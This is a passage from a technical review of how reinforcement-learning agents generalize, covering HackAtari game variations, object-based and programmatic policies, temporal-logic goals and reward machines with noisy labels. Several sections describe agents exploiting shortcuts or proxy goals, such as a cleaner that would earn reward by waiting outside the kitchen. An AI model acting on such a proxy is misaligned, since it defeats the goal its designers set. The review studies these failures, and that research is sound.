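Pong and Kangaroo could be unusual, so Delfosse and colleagues (2025) looked for similar failures across many games. They built HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, by changing values in each game's memory while it runs. Most of the variations make the game easier or change only its appearance. Added difficulty can't explain a low score on an easier game, so such a score suggests that the agent had relied on something inessential.

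The main comparison used 32 variations of 17 games, with agents trained only on the originals. About 130 people played 15 of the games as a check that the changes had made them simpler. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a variation for 15 minutes.

People's scores rose sharply on 11 games and noticeably on two more. They fell slightly on BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. The variation always came last, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The agents' results were very different:

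| Game and change | People | PPO, pixels | IMPALA, pixels | PPO, background masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 278 → 11 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 112 → 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 94 → 80 |

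The last column is for a simple object-based agent, which sees the game's objects without the background. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, this agent was excellent at dodging moving cars but never got the chicken across once the cars had stopped.

SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. The versions with decision trees lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games that people played. Changes of colour barely affected object-based agents, but all of them lost a great deal on most changes to the gameplay. SCoBots therefore have a real but limited advantage, and it is hard to trace to one cause because a SCoBot differs from a pixel agent in its objects, its relations and its tree all at once.

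#### A pixel agent that held up

IMPALA, a pixel agent trained on many copies of a game in parallel, complicates the case for object-based agents. It lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, but it did extremely well on some of the others, and its average score on the variations stayed above the expert human level. In the shooting game StarGunner, its score rose from about 167,000 to 878,000 when the flying enemies stood still. In Pong, it won by 9 points in the original game and by 6 against the motionless opponent.

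So an agent can avoid the worst effects of the Pong shortcut without an explicit list of objects. HackAtari gives IMPALA's training method as the likely reason. IMPALA's network could be another reason, but the paper describes its PPO agent's network in two incompatible ways, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

#### What a low score means

A low score on an easier game does not show what the agent had learned. People with half an hour's experience earned more than 2,000 points in Kangaroo without monkeys, but the agents earned none, presumably because they had learned to punch monkeys and the monkeys were gone. Langosco and colleagues' test attributes the same agent's behavior to a wrong reward in the original game, where it scores well, and to misgeneralization in the easier one, where it scores badly.

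Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. They tested agents on 15 of these games and again found that performance dropped on most modifications, including those that made the game simpler. The Kangaroo shortcut reappeared too. They warn that some modifications change the objective, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. The extra police cars in BankHeist seem to be an example, because that variation also increases the reward for each robbery.

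### Positions relative to what?

Object-based agents can also do worse than pixel agents, depending on how they receive positions. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compared absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen, with coordinates measured from an "anchor" object, which in most games was the player's own character.

In the game Asterix, suppose the player is at (1, 0) and a cauldron that it should collect is at (1, 5). In another scene the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9). The absolute coordinates are all different, and an agent may have to learn the right response twice. Subtracting the player's position gives (0, 5) both times. More generally, if the player is at a, an object is at p, and the whole scene moves by b, the relative position stays the same:

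(p + b) − (a + b) = p − a.

The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games and scored them on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The pixel agent scored 0.69. With absolute coordinates, a simple network scored 0.62 and a transformer scored 0.54, both worse than the pixel agent even though they received clean object data. With relative coordinates, the simple network scored 0.77 and the transformer scored 1.10.

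The difference was larger on ten HackAtari variations that the agents had not trained on. With absolute coordinates, the simple network lost 62% of its performance and the transformer lost 30%. With relative coordinates, they lost 7% and 4%. The pixel agent lost 7%.

This result is compatible with the HackAtari study, in which SCoBots held up better than pixel agents, because SCoBots receive distances between objects, which are relative positions. Both results fit the idea that relations improve robustness more than the objects themselves do. An earlier test by Delfosse and colleagues (2024) could not have shown this, because it used only the original games. In that test, removing the relations clearly hurt network agents on only one of nine games, since a network can work out the distances for itself, but it hurt decision trees on six.

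The two studies are only loosely comparable, however. Derstroff and colleagues used one variation per game and trained their agents for 40 million frames, whereas most of the agents in the main HackAtari comparison had 200 million. They also averaged only the middle half of the results, so a complete failure in one or two games might not show up in the average. Their ten variations included Pong with an invisible opponent, but we can't tell from the average how the agents did on it.

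The choice of anchor matters too. In a custom game of tag, the agent had 500 time steps to catch a moving target as often as it could. It made 22.4 catches with the player as the anchor, 20.7 with the target, 1.4 with a fixed landmark, and 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object. Coordinates measured from the landmark also stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so protection against shifts cannot fully explain the improvement. The agent needs the relations that matter for its decisions, and so far a person has to choose them.

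Relative coordinates alone would not remove the Pong shortcut, because the unguided SCoBot relied on the height of the opponent's paddle relative to its own, which is a relative coordinate.

### Where the list of objects comes from

In their main experiments, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) used OCAtari, a tool that reads nearly perfect object data from the game's memory, instead of training the first stage of their SCoBots. The entry for the ball therefore almost always referred to the actual ball, and much of the symbol grounding problem was solved before the agent began to learn.

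In a test of the network version of SCoBots, the extractor missed objects 5% of the time, and the positions it gave had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The agents learned about as well as they did without these errors on every game except Kangaroo. This is encouraging, but an extractor that consistently confuses two kinds of object would be harder to cope with than one that makes random errors.

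Grandien and colleagues built the first SCoBot that learns to find objects on its own. One network locates objects on the screen and describes their appearance, without labelled examples. A clustering algorithm sorts the objects into classes by appearance, and a simple tracker follows them from frame to frame. A second network learns to play from the resulting relations, and another algorithm converts that network into a set of if-then rules.

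The results varied a lot between games:

| Game | Rules with exact objects | Rules with learned objects | Pixel agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Boxing | 91.2 | 51.8 | 90.3 |

These are the best settings for each game. In Pong, the other three settings with learned objects all produced rules that lost on average. In Skiing, the extractor often mistook trees for the player, so it was probably too unreliable to use. Grandien and colleagues conclude that errors can accumulate from one stage to the next, which is a drawback of splitting the agent into readable parts. The scores come from the original games, so they measure skill in familiar conditions.

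More recent work still often starts from exact object data. *JAXtari* takes this data directly from the state of the rebuilt game. Derstroff and colleagues assume a perfect object extractor and leave the effect of detection errors to later research.

This limits even the strongest result for object-based agents, which is their resistance to colour changes. A tool that reads the game's memory still identifies the boxer correctly when it is recoloured red. An extractor that sorts objects by appearance, like the one Grandien and colleagues trained, might put the red boxer in the wrong class. The agent would then act on a concept with the wrong meaning, even though its rules would look as sensible as before.

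## Policies written as programs and decision trees

An agent that perceives named objects can still choose its actions with an opaque network. Some researchers have replaced that network with a short program or a decision tree. Between 2018 and 2021, several papers reported that such policies handled new situations far better than networks did. A 2025 reanalysis traced much of the difference to how the researchers had trained the networks. People can also read these policies and notice what they have not learned. That benefit, already seen in Pong, has held up better than the reported advantage in new situations.

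### A small language for a small robot

A programmatic policy is a program that chooses an agent's actions, usually written in a deliberately small language. One such language controls a robot in Karel, a simulated grid world. The robot can sense whether the squares in front of it, to its left and to its right are clear, and whether there is a marker on its own square. It can move, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. The language combines these with "if", "else", "while" and "repeat". With slightly tidied punctuation, this program takes the robot through a maze to a marker:

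```
while noMarkersPresent:
    if rightIsClear:
        turnRight
        move
    else if frontIsClear:
        move
    else:
        turnLeft
```

The robot keeps a wall on its right until it reaches the marker. The program doesn't depend on the size of the maze, so it works as well in a maze of 100 by 100 squares as in one of 8 by 8, provided the wall leads to the marker.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, expected programs to generalize because a restricted language builds in assumptions that the learner carries into new situations. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, argued more precisely that a class of policies should contain one that works in every environment, and that the learner should be able to find it from limited data. They argued that small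 programs with a few internal states meet both conditions.

### The original results

Verma and colleagues trained a network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, using 29 sensors, and then searched for a program that imitated it. People supplied a template for the program, built from a standard type of controller that reduces the gap between a sensor reading and a target. Without the template, 12 hours of searching found no program that could finish a race. The acceleration program for one track uses only two sensors. It sets the target engine-speed reading to 0.44 when the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and to 0.40 otherwise.

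The network was faster than the programs on the two training tracks, but it crashed on all four unseen tracks after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the programs finished all four.

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduces LEAPS, a system that writes programs in Karel. LEAPS learns a map of possible programs that places those with similar behaviour close together, then searches the map for a program that earns a high reward. On two tasks, climbing stairs and escaping a maze, its programs scored a perfect 1.00 on both small grids and 100 by 100 grids. None of the other methods tested scored above 0.10 on the large grids.

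In Inala and colleagues' parking task, a car has to get out of a space between two parked cars. Their policy is a state machine, a program that is always in one of a few modes. One mode drives the car forward and left until it is close to the car in front, and another reverses it to the right until it is close to the car behind. The program alternates between these modes until the car can get out, and a last mode straightens the car. A tighter space only requires more repetitions, so the same program should still work. The neural policies they trained did not generalize to tighter spaces.

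### How fast the car drives

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, reran all three comparisons. They suspected that the racing programs had survived the unseen tracks because they drove slowly. Verma and colleagues had themselves noted that their programs steered much more gently than the network. To test the idea, Rajabpour and colleagues changed one number, β, in the reward that the network receives at each step:

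βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. For a car pointing straight along the track, this simplifies to V(β − |d|). If |d| is 1 at the edge of the track, going faster increases the reward anywhere on the track with the original β of 1, but only in the middle half with a β of 0.5.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Networks, β = 0.5 | Share of β = 0.5 networks that finished |
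|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 learned it |
| G-Track-2 (unseen) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% of the 13 |
| E-Road (unseen) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% of the 13 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 learned it |
| Alpine-2 (unseen) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% of the 4 |
| Ruudskogen (unseen) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% of the 4 |

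The lap times fit the hypothesis. The cautious networks were slower on the training tracks, and most of those that had learned to finish there also finished on new tracks. They did not need to be as slow as the program to do so, since they had faster laps than the program on Aalborg and on both tracks paired with Aalborg.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs would also have failed on new tracks if the search had found faster programs. If so, the programs were safer on new tracks partly because the search was worse at maximizing the reward. That protection would disappear as program search improves.

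The crashes of 2018 are weak evidence of what neural drivers can do now. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues, 2026) trained a single policy that reliably raced 100 unfamiliar vehicles in the realistic simulator Gran Turismo 7.

### What the agent can see

The Karel comparison had a different problem. One of Trivedi and colleagues' neural agents saw the whole grid, so its input changed size with the grid and they had to retrain it from scratch on the large one. Its score of 0.00 there shows a failure to learn the large task rather than a failure to generalize from the small one. A second agent, which used a type of memory network called an LSTM, received the same few perceptions as the programs, but it never properly learned to climb stairs even on the small grid. Its clearest failure to generalize was in the maze, where its score fell from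 1.00 to 0.04.

Rajabpour and colleagues gave the programs' perceptions to a simpler network with no memory, and added the robot's last action as an input. The extra input matters on the stairs, where the surrounding squares can look the same whether the robot is going up or down. They trained the network 30 times. Each cell below gives the score on the small grid, then the score at 100 by 100:

| Task | LEAPS programs | LSTM | Simple network |
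|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Escape a maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff: add to existing markers | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner: collect a marker from each corner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester: collect a marker from every square | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

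The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and clearly beat them on two more. On Harvester, both kinds of policy failed at the larger size.

A robot that senses only its immediate surroundings cannot learn a rule such as "go to column 8", because it cannot tell which column it is in. This sparse perception gives the same protection as leaving "right wall" out of the toy goal language, and it protects both networks and programs. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the LSTM had it too. Rajabpour and colleagues think the LSTM was simply harder to train. They also ran their own search over training settings, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

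### Which training runs count

The success rates of 69% to 100% in racing exclude every network that failed to learn its training track. That is reasonable for measuring whether a learned skill carries over, but the failures also matter to someone choosing a method. Counting all the networks, about a third of those trained on G-Track-1 and just over a quarter of those trained on Aalborg could finish any given unseen track. Verma and colleagues' results cover three programs, all of which finished.

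In the parking task, the choice of measure decides which side wins. Rajabpour and colleagues trained both kinds of policy on spaces between 12.0 and 13.5 units long and tested them on spaces between 11.0 and 12.0, with 100 starting positions in each setting:

| | State machines (30 runs) | Networks (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that solved every training position | 2 | 6 |
| Runs that solved every test position | 2 | 0 |
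| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in the test | 16% | 18% |

If we count only the runs that mastered training, as in racing, both state machines succeeded in the test and none of the six networks did. But the networks' average success in the test was very slightly higher. Rajabpour and colleagues lean towards the state machines but conclude that the task is hard for both. There are too few runs to settle much, but the results suggest that Inala and colleagues were right about one of their conditions, that some state machine works in the tighter spaces. They seem to have been too optimistic about the other, that the search will find it, since 28 of 30 searches did not.

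*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, a later version of the reanalysis, applies much the same two conditions to both programs and networks: expressivity, meaning that the policy can represent a solution that generalizes, and discoverability, meaning that training can find it. In the cases studied, both kinds of policy were expressive enough, but the networks needed changes to their training before it could find such a solution.

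Expressivity and discoverability apply to goals as well as skills, but none of these three benchmarks tests goals. When a car crashes on a sharp bend or a robot gets lost on a larger grid, its skill has failed to generalize. The original claims and the reanalysis are therefore both about capability misgeneralization.

### A maze that needs a queue

Rajabpour and colleagues leave open the possibility that programs have an advantage. They argue that researchers have been testing programs on problems that are too easy for networks, and they propose a harder one called SparseMaze. Its corridors are two squares wide, so following a wall may no longer lead to the goal. To find the shortest path, an agent has to keep track of where it has been. The usual algorithms do this with a stack or a queue, data structures that networks have trouble learning to imitate.

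FunSearch has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. After 21 rounds it arrived at breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores a maze outward from the start and keeps the squares still to be explored in a queue. The program scored 1.00 on both 20-by-20 and 100-by-100 mazes, while a network with memory scored 0.09 and 0.11, respectively.

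This evidence is weaker than it looks from the scores. The network never learned the small maze, so it had little to generalize. Rajabpour and colleagues also describe the agent as sensing only the squares around it, but the winning program reads the position of every wall and of the goal, and plans the whole route before the robot moves. The language model's prompt included instructions for getting this information. What the agent can see is therefore a confound here too, this time in favour of the program.

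The general point about long problems may still be right. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, 2026) found that language models trained to find shortest paths did well on unfamiliar maps but consistently failed when the paths were longer than in training, even with extra computation at inference time. However, the program that solved SparseMaze came from a language model, which is itself a neural network, and a network that can write and run a search algorithm does not have to imitate one internally.

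When a language model writes the program, the goal can also come from the task description. The CoinRun agent had only its reward to learn from, whereas the instructions for SparseMaze stated that the robot must reach a goal marker. *EliteTable* (2026), another program-search system, includes the objective and task documentation in its prompts, and for one walking task even the details of the reward. The paper therefore describes its method as search with documented knowledge of the task. If such a program pursues the intended goal in a new situation, this may be due more to the description than to the program's structure.

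*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (2026) goes further, using a compiler that turns each stated goal in a survival game into a readable program. The researchers test the compiler on goals with more stages than any in training, but the goals are again given. The field's other habit, testing on small grid worlds, is also changing slowly. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) criticizes this habit and offers 14 games with continuous movement instead.

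### A decision tree that ignored the goal

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) provides the best example of a readable but flawed policy. Its method, SYMPOL, trains a decision tree directly by RL, whereas the SCoBots' trees are copied from trained networks. Copying can greatly reduce performance. On a pendulum swing-up task, a network scored −191 on average, a small tree copied from a network scored −1,251, and a SYMPOL tree scored −323.

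A tree is hard to train this way because its questions have yes-or-no answers, and gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly. SYMPOL treats the answers as smooth only when it calculates how to adjust the tree. When the tree acts, SYMPOL uses the yes-or-no answers, so the tree that people read is exactly the policy that earned the reward.

Marton and colleagues trained such a tree on DistShift, a small room with lava. The goal square was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. Each decision in the tree depends on whether a certain kind of object is on a certain square near the agent. The tree solved the task consistently, with an average score of 0.939, compared with 0.951 for an ordinary network.

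*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* describes the same agent. The agent's decision tree makes it keep an empty square on its left, which in this room amounts to following the wall, and stops it from stepping into lava. The tree has no rule for getting around lava or reaching the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did ordinary neural networks.

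Marton and colleagues present this as goal misgeneralization, but as with Pong, getting stuck looks more like a lost skill.

The tree could have expressed the right policy by testing where the goal square was, and it did so after Marton and colleagues retrained it with the goal and lava in random places. The new tree recognizes the goal, walks into it and avoids lava and walls. So the tree structure did not prevent the failure, and changing the training levels fixed it, much as moving the coin in a few levels had largely fixed the failure in CoinRun. The researchers do not report retraining the ordinary networks on random rooms, but that would very likely have helped them too.

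In the Karel mazes, reading a policy can reveal something that its score does not. If the episode ends when the robot reaches the marker, a policy that follows the wall and never checks for the marker would score as well as one that looks for it, so a perfect score on 100 by 100 mazes could come from either. Anyone who reads the two programs can tell them apart without designing a maze in which the wall leads somewhere else.

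People other than a program's designers may also be able to do this. Trivedi and colleagues asked non-experts with a basic understanding of programming to improve programs that performed badly on three Karel tasks. Three edits raised the reward by 97% on average, and five edits by 125%. But the programs they were fixing lacked skill. Repeating the experiment with programs that skilfully pursue a wrong goal would better test whether readers notice such a goal, but no one has done this. Marton and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in a room designed to produce it.

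Software can also check a program. Verma and colleagues proved that when the engine-speed readings have barely changed over the last few steps, their acceleration program cannot change its command by more than 0.49 from one step to the next. They could not prove this for their network, which was too large for the tools of the time. But a proof covers only the properties someone specifies. If Marton and colleagues read the DistShift tree correctly, it could have been proved never to step into lava, but that proof would not have covered whether the tree pursues the goal.

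All of this depends on the policy being small. SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, whereas VIPER, the copying method used to make the SCoBots' trees, can produce trees with 1,000. Small trees did about as well as networks on most of the grid tasks, but on a spacecraft-landing task SYMPOL averaged −57 and an ordinary network averaged 241. A designer who needs the network's performance on such a task has to give up the readable policy.

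## Goals written in temporal logic and reward machines

A designer who needs a network's skill can keep the network as the policy and write only the goal in a readable form. The network receives this goal as an input, often written in linear temporal logic or as a reward machine. Agents trained this way can follow many formulas they have never seen, as long as they have reliable information about which symbols are true. Without it, they can badly misjudge their progress towards a correctly written goal.

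### An instruction in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes how events should unfold over time. Each of its symbols, such as "key" or "lava", is true or false at any given moment. The symbols combine through ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not), F (eventually), G (always) and U (until). The instruction "reach the red key, then the door, never the lava" becomes

F(key ∧ F door) ∧ G ¬lava.

The agent must at some point be at the key and, then or later, at the door, and it must never be in the lava. It may visit the door before it has the key, as long as it returns to the door afterward. A designer can rule out the early visit by adding ¬door U key.

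A program can turn a formula like this into a reward. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the agent 1 point once the formula is certain to hold whatever happens next, and −1 once it is certain to fail. Either event ends the episode. Under this rule, the translation above is a bad one. No finite stretch of good behaviour guarantees that the agent will never enter the lava, so it can lose a point but never gain one. Standing still scores as well as fetching the key. The rule suits only formulas that a finite number of steps can settle, such as

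¬lava U (key ∧ (¬lava U door)),

which tells the agent to avoid the lava until it is at the key, and then until it is at the door.

The first formula is a faithful translation of the English, and a reader who didn't know the scoring rule would probably miss the problem. The mistake is a misspecified reward rather than goal misgeneralization, but it shows that a readable goal can still contain errors that are hard to see.

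### Formulas the agents had never seen

Much of the current work on agents that follow arbitrary formulas builds on LTL2Action. Its main technique is "progression", which rewrites the formula after every step so that it contains only what remains to be done. Once the agent has reached the key, the second formula above shrinks to ¬lava U door. The network therefore doesn't need a memory of what the agent has already done.

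Vaezipoor and colleagues tested this in LetterWorld, a 7-by-7 grid with twelve letters, each on two squares. Some tasks asked the agent to visit several sequences of letters, in any mixture that kept each sequence in order. Others added letters that it had to avoid, which changed as the task went on. There were more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible tasks of the first kind and 970 million of the second, so nearly every test task was new. The researchers also tried tasks larger than any in training. The table gives the average total reward of their best version, where 1 means that the agent always succeeded:

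| Kind of task | Same size as in training | Longer sequences | More sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to visit | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Letters to visit and avoid | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |

Doubling the length of the sequences did not hurt performance on the avoidance tasks, but increasing the number of parallel sequences from two to three did. A recurrent network that received the original formula without progression averaged −0.35 on those larger tasks, so it broke the rules more often than it completed the task.

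#### One step at a time

*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) introduces GenZ-LTL, a system that leaves less of the task to the network. GenZ-LTL converts the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages connected by arrows. Each stage gives the agent something to reach and a set of things to avoid. The network trains only on single steps of this kind, and at test time a program gives it these steps one at a time. Training treats the things to avoid as hard constraints, whereas earlier methods only reduced the reward for touching them.

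The harder test was ZoneEnv, where a simulated robot with distance sensors drives among randomly placed coloured zones. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs across eight complex formulas. LTL2Action's success rate ranged from 3% to 94% and was lowest on the longer formulas. On LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL's success rate was between 93% and 100%.

These scores are good evidence that the whole system reliably recombines familiar steps, but they are little evidence about the network's own systematicity, because the automaton does the recombining. For the network, a new formula is only a new sequence of practised steps.

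In ZoneEnv, GenZ-LTL goes further and hides the zones' colours from the network. The network receives only one set of distances to the zones it should reach and another to the zones it should avoid. It therefore cannot develop a lasting preference for red things like the one Brown and Young's maze agents developed. Hiding the colours requires sensors that report each colour separately and correctly.

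Some kinds of formula remain difficult. One required the robot to keep returning to blue and green zones forever and never touch yellow or magenta. In episodes ten times as long as those in training, GenZ-LTL touched a forbidden zone in 7% of runs, compared with 39% for DeepLTL, an earlier system that processes a whole sequence of steps. Formulas can also include a step that is impossible in the current layout, such as standing in blue and green at once when no zones overlap. GenZ-LTL abandons such a step after a time limit and tries an alternative if the formula has one, whereas the older systems got stuck.

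#### Steps that spoil later steps

Taking one step at a time fails when an early choice ruins a later step. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) let the network see the later steps too, each written as a short logical formula. They tried this in a chess-like environment where many symbols can be true at once. An expanded paper with the same title (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea into a system called StructLTL.

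A test of planning used a version of ZoneEnv in which all the green zones vanish when the robot first enters a purple one. The robot can then complete the instruction "visit purple and visit green, in either order" only by visiting green first. GenZ-LTL succeeded in 51% of runs and StructLTL in 95%. On a longer formula that also involved red and yellow, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 13% and StructLTL in 81%.

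The researchers also tested new combinations of symbols within a single step. In a simulated warehouse, the agent can carry a crate and a vase and can be in region A, in region B or at a door. For this test, no training formula joined more than two symbols with "and", while every test formula joined three:

| New instruction | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL variant | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold crate and vase in region A | 78% | 77% | 97% |
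| Hold crate and vase in region B | 70% | 75% | 96% |
| Hold crate and vase at the door | 70% | 57% | 95% |
| Hold both in region A, then put both down there | 4% | 59% | 96% |
| Hold both in region B, then put both down there | 11% | 65% | 89% |
| Hold both at the door, then put both down there | 12% | 45% | 77% |

The GenZ-LTL variant could not hide the symbols, because the warehouse sensors don't divide neatly by symbol. DeepLTL treats every combination of true symbols as a separate item, so it benefits little when two combinations share a crate. StructLTL builds its representation of a formula from representations of the individual symbols, in the order in which the logic combines them.

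The kind of structure also matters. When Jackermeier and colleagues replaced this encoder with a general-purpose graph network, a type the 2025 version had used, the agent learned quickly at first, but then training became unstable. StructLTL was not always the best method. It succeeded in 80% of runs, compared with 93% for the GenZ-LTL variant, on a formula that forbade the agent from touching any object until it had reached region A, then required it to go to the door and on to region B.

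### What the formulas leave untested

In these four papers, the researchers gave the agents the meanings of the symbols. An error-free labelling function reported which symbols were true, and the vocabulary stayed the same from training to test, except in some preliminary experiments where Vaezipoor and colleagues used new symbols. The tests are therefore like SCAN in that the agent doesn't have to work out what the task is.

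They also differ from CoinRun in a way that favours the agents, because the positions of the zones and objects change in every episode, and so does the goal. An agent that always headed for red would lose reward when a formula required green. Training therefore includes many situations that distinguish one goal from another, which probably helps agents learn the right goal at least as much as the logic does. The logic helps indirectly, because a program can generate an almost unlimited number of formulas and their rewards.

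None of the tests moves a symbol that stayed in one place throughout training, the way the CoinRun test moved the coin. The warehouse's two regions and its door are always in the same places, so we can't tell from the scores whether the agent learned them only as locations. Guo and colleagues left out an existing environment called FlatWorld partly because its coloured regions never move and the agent observes only its own coordinates. An agent trained there could learn "green" only as a location. If someone then moved the green region, we would expect the agent to drive competently to the old spot even though its formula still correctly specified green, which would be goal misgeneralization despite an explicit goal.

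The most plausible safety benefit is that people can read the formula and change it. Even that gets harder as formulas grow. One warehouse task, with B for region B, is

(crate → (crate U B)) U (crate ∧ B ∧ (B U (¬crate ∧ B))),

where → means "if ... then". In English, the agent should pick up a crate and put it down in region B, without dropping it on the way. A wrong symbol in that formula would be easy to overlook. These experiments measure how well agents follow formulas, and they leave open how well people can check them.

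### A reward machine at work

A reward machine does a similar job with stages instead of operators, and programs can translate many LTL formulas into one. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use the example of a robot that has to go to a coffee machine and then to an office. The robot's position alone cannot determine the reward, because reaching the office is worth a point only if the robot has already been to the coffee machine. In simplified form, the reward machine has these arrows:

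- From "no coffee", the symbol "coffee" leads to "has coffee" and earns 0 points.
- From "has coffee", the symbol "office" leads to "done" and earns 1 point.
- If neither arrow applies, the machine stays where it is and the robot earns nothing.

The full machine also has a stage for failures that the robot cannot undo. A successful trip looks like this:

| Robot's move | True symbol | Stage afterwards | Reward |
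|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | no coffee | – |
| Left | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| Right | none | has coffee | 0 |
| Down | none | has coffee | 0 |
| Down | office | done | 1 |

The policy receives the robot's position and the current stage, so it can learn to head for the coffee machine in one stage and the office in the next. People can follow the robot's progress by watching the stages.

The labelling function supplies the second column. If it outputs "coffee" at a photocopier, the machine moves to "has coffee" and the robot heads for the office without any, even though all the machine's transitions are correct.

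### When the labels are uncertain

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have to estimate which symbols are true. In its simplest example, a mining robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. For each square, the robot has only a fixed estimate of the chance that the square contains gold.

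One way to handle the uncertainty is to keep a probability for each stage of the machine and update it after every step. Suppose the robot digs at a square where it puts the chance of gold at 0.3. If its belief that it already has gold is b, it calculates the new belief as

b + (1 − b) × 0.3.

Its remaining doubt shrinks to 70% of what it was. After k digs at the same square, its belief is therefore 1 − 0.7ᵏ:

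| Digs at the same square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's belief that it has gold | 30% | 51% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| Correct probability | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The calculation wrongly treats each dig as independent. The square either contains gold or doesn't, so a second dig gives the same result as the first. Li and colleagues call this method independent belief updating. In their experiment, a robot that used it dug in the same places repeatedly before going to the depot.

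A cruder method, called "naive", treats the most likely label as certain. The robot assigned a 60% chance of gold to a square near the start that actually held pyrite. With the naive method, it typically dug there once, counted the result as gold, and went straight to the depot.

#### The driver and the cleaner

Li and colleagues then trained neural networks in two small simulated worlds. In the first, a driver has to collect a package and return home past a traffic light. The penalty for running a red light comes only when the driver gets home. The car's single camera faces forward, so the driver can't see the light when reversing through the junction. The naive agent often reversed through, even on red, because it got through faster. The chance of red was usually below one half, so the crossing wasn't marked as a violation in the agent's labels.

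In the second world, a cleaner must make sure the dishes, stove and rubbish are all dealt with before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the cleaner can't tell until it enters the kitchen. With independent updating, it treated each moment in the foyer as a new one-in-three chance that a chore was done, and often never entered the kitchen. After ten steps, its belief that any one chore was done would be 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%. If it tracks the chores separately, its belief that all three were done would be about 95%, but the correct figure is 1 in 27, or just under 4%.

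| Method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Digs up pyrite and delivers it | Reverses through the red light | Does the chores |
| Independent updating | Digs in the same places repeatedly | Waits for green | Wanders outside the kitchen |
| Modelling the linked errors | Digs in several places | Waits for green | Does the chores |

Neither simple method is safe everywhere. The naive cleaner assumed that no chore was done, since each was more likely undone than done, and it succeeded because this mistake happened to send it into the kitchen. Independent updating worked at the traffic light because it could represent some doubt about whether it had run a red light.

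#### What kind of failure this is

The driver and the cleaner already behaved badly in the situations they trained in, so their failures aren't goal misgeneralization, even though they seem to pursue proxy goals such as "believe that the kitchen is clean". Li and colleagues also gave the agents the true reward during training, so delivering pyrite earned nothing. The problem was the policies' input, in which a robot with pyrite and a robot with gold could appear to be at the same stage.

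Calculating the true reward requires knowing the true labels. Outside a simulator, designers may have to calculate the reward from the same uncertain labels that the agent uses. We can infer that this would be worse, because a cleaner rewarded for estimating that the kitchen was clean would maximise its reward by waiting in the foyer. The reward would be misspecified, but the written goal would look sensible to anyone who checked it because the error would be in the labelling function.

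### Modelling the linked errors

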